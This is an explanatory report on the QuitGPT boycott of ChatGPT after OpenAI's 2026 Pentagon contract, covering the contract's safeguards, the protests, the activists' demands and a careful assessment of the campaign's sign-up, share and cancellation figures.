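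On Friday 27 February, Trump said he would order federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the company be labeled a supply chain risk. Late that night, Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI had reached its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Reports differ on the date of his post because it was already 28 February in some time zones.

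Altman had just expressed solidarity with Anthropic over its two limits, so the timing of OpenAI's Pentagon deal looked terrible. By Saturday, Reddit and X users were posting "Cancel ChatGPT". Tom's Guide's *The 'QuitGPT' movement gains steam* (2026) reproduced a Reddit thread that told subscribers to cancel Plus, "burn their compute on the way out" and switch to Claude. Soon afterwards, #CancelChatGPT was trending, according to Communicate Online's *OpenAI faces boycott after Pentagon AI deal*.

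### What OpenAI had agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on Saturday, lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two match Anthropic's. OpenAI argued that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

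OpenAI relied partly on how it would supply the models, which would run only in the cloud, with the company's own safety filters and the involvement of OpenAI staff with security clearances. OpenAI said that cloud-only models could not power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model running on the weapon itself. It also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

But the contract allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", and many of its limits depend on what existing rules forbid. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a Pentagon memo from January had apparently removed a requirement for human judgment over the use of force. In response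 to worries that the rules could change, OpenAI said the contract locked in the laws and policies in force when it was signed. That would not help much if Human Rights Watch read the memo correctly, because the Pentagon would already have loosened its policy a month before.

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reached a similar conclusion after several readers went through national security law. They found wide loopholes in the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and thought the Pentagon could change many of those rules at any time.

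The cloud-only argument also leaves out much of what worries critics of military AI. The model behind a chatbot can summarize intelligence and recommend targets from a server while a person approves each strike. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, told The New Arab in April that AI can suggest so many targets that people cannot meaningfully check them.

OpenAI soon made concessions on surveillance. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention the purchased records that Amodei had warned about. On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced an added clause that bans deliberate surveillance of Americans and explicitly covers data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the models without a new agreement.

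*Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Altman admitted the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He later apologized for its tone and said the memo was out of date.

OpenAI did not mention QuitGPT when it changed the contract, and the campaign was only one source of pressure. More than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI could replace a lost subscriber much more easily than a senior researcher, so pressure from its own staff may well have influenced the decision more than the boycott did.

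### The new front page

By the start of March, QuitGPT's organizers had replaced their headline about Trump's biggest donors with "ChatGPT takes Trump's killer robot deal. It's time to quit." (The Daily Star, *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises*).

Under it, they told visitors that Altman had "swooped in and accepted the Pentagon's corrupt deal" within hours of Anthropic's refusal. They were right that OpenAI had accepted a contract for any lawful purpose, but went too far in adding that this meant "including killer robots and mass surveillance", since OpenAI had said it would allow neither. The defensible complaint was that OpenAI's promises might not hold.

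The organizers kept the old grievances below the new headline. A forum post, *QuitGPT*, pairs that headline with a summary of the case against Brockman and ICE that appears to be the site's own. The summary calls Brockman the largest donor in the super PAC's "latest year-end report" and says that ICE uses OpenAI's technology "for recruitment". Both claims are worded more carefully than the versions that spread on Instagram three weeks earlier.

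The organizers could react so quickly because they had built almost everything they needed in February and already had a large following on social media. They had to write a new reason to quit, but they kept the running total, the site's invitation to join, the advice against Grok and the same five suggested chatbots.

The suggested chatbots were a poor match for the boycott's new reason. Tom's Guide noted that Google had removed an explicit ban on weapons and surveillance work from its AI rules the year before, but Gemini stayed on the list. Claude was a stranger recommendation for opponents of military AI, because the US military was using it to analyze data for strikes on Iran. Subscribers who moved to Claude were rewarding Anthropic for the two limits it had set, but they were also paying a military contractor.

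### Followers of the campaign and readers of the news

Someone who saw Altman's announcement could cancel ChatGPT without having heard of QuitGPT, but journalists often treated everyone who left that weekend as part of the campaign. Tom's Guide used "QuitGPT" and "Cancel ChatGPT" almost interchangeably, though it warned that the posts might come from a vocal minority.

Some of the posts look independent of QuitGPT. Its organizers had never asked people to waste OpenAI's computing power before leaving, and they listed Confer ahead of Claude. The Reddit thread recommended Claude alone, which makes sense as a response to Anthropic's refusal. Claude also rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend, while Confer, Alpine and Lumo got no comparable attention.

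Other people came to QuitGPT because they had seen the news of the Pentagon deal and wanted to do something about it. The campaign offered them a form, a list of alternatives and, a few days later, a protest. Supporters who had joined in early February over the donation or ICE now had another reason to stay away from ChatGPT. Nobody has measured the size of these groups.

The organizers gave different accounts of their part in the jump in uninstalls on 28 February. A spokesperson told The New Arab in April that it was "not possible to say exactly" whether the campaign had contributed. In *Raving Against the Machine*, the organizers took more credit, mentioning the uninstalls alongside the Pentagon deal, "which we were successful in publicizing".

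The spokesperson's answer is the better one. Trump, Hegseth, Altman and Amodei had put the dispute at the top of the news without activists' help, and the surge began within a day of Altman's post. Most of the surge would probably have happened without QuitGPT. The campaign's most likely contribution was spending a month telling people that ChatGPT was easy to replace, which made quitting an obvious response once they were angry.

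### The rally on 3 March

QuitGPT called a rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters for Tuesday 3 March, from 4 to 6 p.m. Platformer's reporter, who attended, put the crowd at about three dozen. Snappr's *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* gave 50 to 75, but the photography company did not explain its figure. *2026 San Francisco OpenAI Pentagon Protest* (2026), a photographer's account on thomashunter.name, gave "around one hundred".

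These counts may all have been made honestly, since people come and go during a two-hour rally and observers may differ on whether to include bystanders. Even the highest is tiny compared with the 2.5 million supporters the campaign claimed that week. The comparison is a little unfair, because most supporters lived nowhere near San Francisco and had joined a boycott they could take part in from a phone. But it does show that the online total was a poor measure of people's willingness to do more. For comparison, about 200 people had marched on Virginia's capitol over data centers the month before.

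Protesters chanted against a "robot war" and chalked "No killer robots" and "Quit your job!" on the sidewalk for OpenAI's employees to read. Rachel Zubrin told Local News Matters (2026) that the Pentagon contract was "absolutely unforgivable" and that she did not want "big brother" watching everyone. Niki Dupuis, who had followed the changes to the contract, doubted that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's and said, "I don't personally feel confident about it yet."

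River Bellamy, a software engineer, was most troubled by the government's punishment of Anthropic. "People have the right to say no to a contract," he told Platformer. OpenAI had publicly opposed the supply chain label, but Bellamy thought the company had been complicit by taking the work. One organizer wore a cardboard robot mask and called himself "The Last Friendly Robot". He said he had worked in technology and had come to Silicon Valley to build things that made people free.

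Others had come with broader worries. Perrin Milliken, who worked for a climate nonprofit, talked about privacy when Farrell interviewed her. She told Platformer that she had been concerned about data centers' use of water and electricity. She had not followed the Pentagon dispute closely, but the week's events had pushed her to replace ChatGPT with Gemini. "It was scary how quickly they were fine with whatever the government wanted," she said.

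Rick Girling, a retired teacher who avoided AI altogether, said, "I hate billionaires." He pointed to a picture of a humanoid robot on a sign as an example of what he feared. When the reporter explained that it was an AI-generated image of Altman and Hegseth posing with the Terminator, Girling replied that it looked "so real."

David Krueger, a computer science professor who believes AI could cause human extinction, told the crowd that AI would "kill everybody". He hoped to form a "broad anti-AI coalition". QuitGPT's organizers did not want to lead such a coalition, and most of the protesters who spoke to Platformer used AI regularly, some every day. Several had no subscription to cancel because they already preferred Claude.

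Platformer's reporter thought the group was not yet a coalition. Its members agreed that OpenAI should not help normalize military AI, but on little else. This variety of views had helped QuitGPT online, where people could click the same button for different reasons, but at a rally it made it harder to say what OpenAI would have to do to satisfy the crowd. OpenAI did not respond to Platformer's request for comment. It had announced the contract changes the night before the rally, so the protest cannot have caused them.

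### New demands and student groups

After the deal, the organizers added to their conditions for ending the boycott. They still wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to technology super PACs, but now also wanted the company to bar anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They told Psst.org that they would end the boycott only once OpenAI had met the demands and someone had verified it.

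The new conditions were harder to verify than the one about donations, because few people outside the government and OpenAI can see what a model does on a classified network. OpenAI could also say that it had already accepted the new conditions, because they closely resembled its own red lines. The organizers did not explain what proof would satisfy them. The conditions still did not mention ICE's use of GPT-4 to screen job applicants.

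QuitGPT's members also joined other groups' protests. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March to demand that the leading AI companies pause development together, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). The march started at the headquarters of Anthropic, whose chatbot QuitGPT was recommending.

The campaign's clearest offline activity was among students. By spring the organizers reported having people at Harvard, Stanford, Middlebury, Columbia, Northeastern and the University of Edinburgh. One person at Edinburgh had collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than a million dollars a year. If that figure is right, losing the contract could cost OpenAI as much revenue as more than 4,000 people canceling a $20 monthly plan. The organizers did not report that any university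 had ended its contract.

High school students from a conservative town in Minnesota wanted to set up QuitGPT clubs across the state. At the University of California, Berkeley, a group called Fuzznoise planned a QuitGPT rave for the same day as another party in Vermont. The organizers said they liked the idea because nothing is more human than getting ready for a party.

### From June to December

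In June, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing, QuitGPT issued a statement comparing the company to a "greedy" algorithm, which takes the best immediate gain and ignores later consequences. Tom's Guide thought the campaign was unlikely to slow AI adoption. But a listing would help boycotters, because OpenAI would have to publish regular accounts, where investors could see any fall in revenue.

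The organizers then returned to political donations. Their Bleeding the Future campaign asked politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future, the AI industry super PAC that Brockman helped fund. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, all Democrats, signed the pledge, along with several candidates for Congress. QuitGPT also sponsored *No AI money in politics*, an Action Network sign-up form aimed at the November midterm elections.

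Leading the Future could not fund candidates directly, so politicians who signed the form were mostly promising to disown its advertising. The form therefore asked them to condemn the super PAC publicly as well as refuse its funding. The organizers repeated an old mistake by writing that "ChatGPT & Palantir" had built the super PAC, though the founders they named were individuals: Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Marc Andreessen.

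In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote that Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. They pointed to voters' support for regulating AI. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. The pledge may have added to that pressure, but it targeted the politicians who benefited from the money, and there is no evidence that it influenced the donors.

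The pledge drive is the organizers' most recent known activity. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that OpenAI's executives had promised to stop donating or that QuitGPT had called off the boycott.

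## How many people joined and how many cancelled

On 10 February 2026, Michelle Kim reported that 17,000 people had signed up on quitgpt.org. Two days later the total on the site was about 700,000, and in May the organizers claimed 4.5 million. Only the first figure counts sign-ups alone, and none of the three counts cancellations. The larger figures include shares on social media and, from early March, what the organizers called app usage data.

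### The campaign's totals

The organizers changed their description of what their counter measured at least twice. In early February, it showed how many people "have joined the boycott". By about 17 February, it showed how many "have taken action", which a footnote defined as "Shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org". The footnote changed in early March. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* quotes the new version, which described the count as an estimate from "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data".

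| When | Total | What it covered | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 17,000 | Sign-ups | Michelle Kim |
| 12 to 18 February | 700,000 | Sign-ups and shares | Financial News |
| Just before the Pentagon deal | 1.2 million | Sign-ups and shares | A forum user |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, shares or sign-ups | Farrant |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Sign-ups, shares and app usage data | TechRounder |
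| May | 4.5 million | People who joined "through social media and the petition" | *Raving Against the Machine* |
| June | 4 million | Sign-ups, shares and app usage data | Tom's Guide |

The total falls between the last two rows, which should not happen in a running total. The organizers gave the higher figure in an interview and the lower one on their website, so they may have rounded up in the interview or not updated the site.

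A forum user saw the 1.2 million figure on the site while Anthropic was still deciding how to answer the Pentagon, so four-fifths of the 1.5 million in the OECD entry were already in the total before the deal. This makes the 1.2 million the most important figure for understanding the second wave.

The total rose by only about 300,000 between then and 2 March. QuitGPT's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers after the news, its operator told Axios (*Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). Then, within days, the organizers added another million to the total.

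Some of that million may come from the app data mentioned in the new footnote. On 2 March Farrant described the total as cancellations, shares and sign-ups, and did not mention app data. Estimates of a surge in uninstalls came out that week. If the organizers added some of those uninstalls to their total, they counted people who deleted ChatGPT without ever hearing of QuitGPT. They did not say which app data they used or how much it added to the total.

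### From 17,000 to 700,000

Sign-ups can hardly have multiplied forty times in two days. Kim's figure of 17,000 may have been a few days old when her article appeared, but that alone would not explain the gap, because Waghela had written on 9 February, the day before Kim's article, that more than 200,000 people had joined. The organizers seem to have already been keeping two counts, one of completed forms and a much larger one that included shares.

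Shares made up nearly 98 percent of the 700,000 if sign-ups were still around 17,000 on 12 February, and about three-quarters if sign-ups had grown tenfold by then.

That many shares is plausible. The Instagram post with Mark Ruffalo had more than 36 million views by 10 February, so one share for every 50 views would have been enough to reach that total.

No source explains how the organizers counted people who shared posts. The phrase "share counts" suggests that they copied the figures platforms display, which would measure shares, not people. Someone who shared three posts would then have added three to the total. Someone who shared a post and also signed up would have counted twice, unless the organizers could match Instagram accounts to forms. Some of the shares may also have come from people mocking the boycott.

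The sign-ups also combined cancellations with other responses, since only one of the boxes on the form recorded a cancellation. A forum user pointed this out and asked how many people had canceled or promised not to pay in future. The organizers could have worked out that number from the form, but there is no sign that they published it.

### How shares became cancellations

Journalists began treating the figures as counts of cancellations almost at once. TechRadar described the 17,000 as people declaring that they "have canceled or will cancel" their subscriptions. Tom's Guide said the 700,000 were "ditching" ChatGPT and had pledged to cancel their $20 Plus plans. It warned that nobody had verified the number, but the larger problem was that most of those people had probably pledged nothing.

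Later writers made stronger claims. Bhargava wrote in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* that more than 2.5 million people had chosen to delete ChatGPT and switch to another chatbot. In the Guardian, Bregman wrote that QuitGPT was asking people to cancel their subscriptions, then added, "More than a million people have answered the call." Readers would naturally take this to mean that a million people had canceled.

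MediaPost's columnist made the most specific mistake, reporting 2.5 million actions, including 1.5 million cancellations of paid subscriptions. The 1.5 million was probably the campaign's total from a few days earlier. In a May interview published by Psst.org, the organizers said they had caused just over 200,000 cancellations, so the columnist's figure was about seven times too high even by their own estimate. In its introduction to the interview, Psst.org credits QuitGPT with mobilizing over four million people to cancel, about twenty times the organizers' estimate.

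FOX 4 and Farrant avoided the problem by listing the different actions with "or" between them. TechRounder devoted most of an article to the distinction between those actions.

The organizers told Psst.org that 4.5 million people had "formally joined the movement", partly through social media. "Formally" is misleading if that count includes people who only shared a post.

### The totals against ChatGPT's size

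The 17,000 sign-ups amount to about one for every 2,100 views of the Instagram post, or about 0.05 percent. This is only a rough guide to how few viewers signed up, because one person may have viewed the post several times and some of those who signed up had heard about the boycott on Reddit or from friends.

If all 17,000 people who signed up had been paying for Plus and canceled, OpenAI would have lost $340,000 a month, or about $4.1 million a year. At its reported 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, the company took in $4.1 million in less than three hours. The real loss must have been smaller, since not every sign-up was a cancellation.

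How much the larger totals matter depends on what they count. The 2.5 million figure equals 0.28 percent of the 900 million weekly users. If all 2.5 million people had canceled Plus, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year. That is 2.4 percent of the $25 billion in annualized revenue that Platformer reported for the end of February, and more than the 2 percent that Scott Galloway thought would alarm investors. If most of them only shared a post, OpenAI lost almost no revenue.

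In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto deliberately guessed high, supposing that 10 million people left and that 5 percent of them had been paying. OpenAI would then lose 500,000 subscriptions and $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4 percent of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026, which he called a "rounding error". His estimate depends heavily on the 5 percent, though, and people angry enough to join a subscription boycott may be more likely than the average user to have a subscription.

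### Uninstalls after the Pentagon deal

The best-known independent figure comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how many people download, use and delete apps. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February, nearly quadrupling.

Lee did not say how many people uninstalled ChatGPT. A 295% jump could be from 10,000 to 39,500 or from 100,000 to 395,000. The percentage therefore cannot support the opening claim of *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* (Ekpotu, 2026) that OpenAI lost "millions of its loyal customers" in one weekend because of the contract. Uninstalling the app also does not cancel a subscription.

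Lee also reported that the daily change in uninstalls had averaged 9 percent over the previous 30 days. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* misreported this as an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", which would mean that 9 percent of users left every day. At that rate, an app that gained no new users would have about 6 percent of its audience left after a month.

The 9 percent daily average doesn't mean uninstalls climbed steadily through February, because at that pace they would have risen thirteenfold. Averages of daily percentage changes tend to be positive even when uninstalls aren't growing. If uninstalls rise by half one day and fall by a third the next, they are back where they started, but the two changes average about plus 8 percent.

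Lee's comparison over several days is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls ran at three times their average for the 30 days from 28 January. Those 30 days cover almost all of QuitGPT's first month, so Sensor Tower's baseline already includes any uninstalls the campaign caused over the donations and ICE. The Pentagon deal evidently led far more people to delete the app in four days than QuitGPT had in any four days before it.

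The organizers told Psst.org that uninstalls had risen "almost 600%" after the deal, but gave no source. Psst.org said it had not verified the claim. The figure is twice Sensor Tower's for the worst day and three times its figure for the four days.

Use of ChatGPT fell much less than the uninstalls suggest. American users of the app dropped 13 percent on that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but many people use it for work or school, so part of the drop probably happens every weekend. Lee put daily users only 2 percent below the previous week. Website visits were down 17 percent on the Sunday, although Lee dated the comparison to 23 February, a Monday. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose 3 percent on 2 March.

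Downloads in the United States followed a similar pattern, falling 13 percent on Saturday after rising 14 percent on Friday, which left them about where they had been on Thursday. The clearest sign of anger was that more than 5,000 people gave ChatGPT one star in Apple's App Store on 2 March, one of the few absolute numbers that Lee published. Some of those reviewers may have kept the app.

The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* gives Sensor Tower's later figures. Uninstalls were up 413 percent year over year in March and 132 percent in April. Part of each increase came from ChatGPT having many more users than in 2025. Its monthly users were up 78 percent in April, so uninstalls per user had risen by only about 30 percent, assuming the figures cover the same countries. The same calculation for March puts uninstalls per user at two to three times the level of a year earlier. People deleted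 ChatGPT in unusual numbers after the deal, but most of that effect had gone by April.

### ChatGPT's shrinking share

Supporters of the boycott also often cited a fall in ChatGPT's US market share from 69.1 to 45.3 percent. Kantrowitz (2026) first published this figure in *New Data* on 3 February, using Apptopia's estimates of daily mobile app users. The period the estimates covered ended in January 2026, just as QuitGPT's founders were coming together, so the boycott could not have caused the fall.

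ChatGPT did not lose users over the year as a whole. Its market share fell by a third, but the market for chatbot apps grew 152 percent. If Apptopia measured that growth in daily users too, ChatGPT's audience grew by about 65 percent. *Gen AI Chatbots*, Apptopia's monthly brief, attributed the lost share to capable new competitors (Blacker, 2026). About a fifth of chatbot users used at least two apps by then, so many people who took up Google's Gemini had not given up ChatGPT.

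Investors could still worry about the trend. Fortune (2026) wrote on 5 February that it might complicate OpenAI's plans to go public.

If the original boycott shows up in usage data, it should show up in February. ChatGPT's share of daily US users fell to 42 percent that month, according to the March issue of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The drop of 3.3 percentage points was somewhat larger than the average monthly loss of 2 points over the previous year.

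QuitGPT may have contributed to the difference, but there are other possible causes. ChatGPT's daily US users had been falling for four months, starting well before the Brockmans' donation became widely known. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o on 13 February. ChatGPT still lost the smallest share of its users among the apps in Apptopia's data, 25 percent compared with 36 percent for Claude and Grok.

Aigazine, citing the web analytics company Similarweb, reported that ChatGPT's monthly app users grew 1.78 percent worldwide from January to February, so the boycott had no visible effect on the global total. The figure is weak evidence about a mostly American campaign, since a few hundred thousand people leaving in one country would barely change a total of that size.

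ChatGPT lost another 3.3 points of US share in March, when the Pentagon deal was in the news. But Apptopia found that its downloads rose 8 percent from February, so new or returning users were replacing at least some of those who had left. Claude's share rose from about 4 to 10 percent that month. That gain is nearly twice ChatGPT's loss, which means many of Claude's new users must have come from other apps, been new to chatbots or kept using ChatGPT as well.

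Apptopia argued in its March issue that Claude owed its success largely to a better product and to campaigns promoting the app, and less to sympathy over the Pentagon dispute. That explanation is reasonable for February, when Claude had been climbing for weeks, but harder to accept for March, when its daily users rose 167 percent just after the dispute made it famous.

By April the movement had slowed. ChatGPT had 38.1 percent of daily US users, barely less than in March, according to Apptopia. Sensor Tower estimated that in June ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach one billion monthly users, as reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

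### The estimate of 200,000 cancellations

The organizers told Psst.org that they had "directly caused over 200,000" cancellations, which is their only known estimate. They did not explain how they arrived at the figure.

The organizers may have calculated their figure of 200,000 cancellations by multiplication, since it is exactly 5 percent of four million, roughly the campaign's total that spring. Galloway had used the same percentage in his own estimates. If the organizers borrowed it, their figure is only as reliable as that total. They could instead have counted the people who ticked the cancellation box on their form. That would be much better evidence, but it still wouldn't prove that those people had canceled, or that they would have stayed without the campaign.

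A figure of 200,000 is plausible. Futurism reported OpenAI's forecast that Plus subscribers would drop by roughly 80 percent to nine million in 2026, which implies about 45 million beforehand. The boycott would have had to persuade only about one in 225 of them, and it had millions of shares and weeks of news coverage.

A loss that small is nearly impossible to detect from outside the company. If 2 percent of Plus subscribers left in an ordinary month, that would already be 900,000 people. Later subscriber numbers won't settle the matter, because OpenAI itself forecast a collapse in Plus subscriptions as it introduced an $8 plan called Go, which it hoped would attract 112 million people.

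The organizers would need even more evidence to support the words "directly caused" than to support the number. They would have to know how many of the 200,000 were already thinking of leaving, as Alfred Stephen was, and how many had canceled over the Pentagon deal without any prompting from the campaign.

If the figure of 200,000 cancellations is accurate, OpenAI would lose $4 million a month, or $48 million a year, which is about 0.2 percent of its annualized revenue.

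The organizers also told Psst.org that the cancellations had reduced OpenAI's "market cap" by $1.5 billion, although the company had no public share price. That figure is about 31 times the $48 million in lost revenue, so the organizers probably multiplied the lost revenue by the ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its sales. This assumes that investors lowered their valuation of the company in proportion to the loss, but nothing suggests that they did.

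Sociologist Dana Fisher told Kim that a boycott needs enough participants to pressure a company, but she did not say how many. Alberto looked for an answer in a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, who had groups of 20 people settle on a shared convention and then planted a minority in each group to push for a different one. Minorities below 25 percent failed, and those that reached 25 percent won over the whole group. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 225 million people.

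Alberto admitted that the experiment concerned social norms in small groups and that people may abandon a product more readily. A more basic difference is that Centola's minorities had to convert everyone else, whereas a boycott can succeed while nearly all of a company's customers stay. Cutting revenue of $25 billion by Galloway's 2 percent would take 2.1 million cancellations, fewer than one in twenty of the 45 million Plus subscribers, if that is the right base to use. By their own estimate, QuitGPT's organizers had achieved about a tenth of those cancellations.
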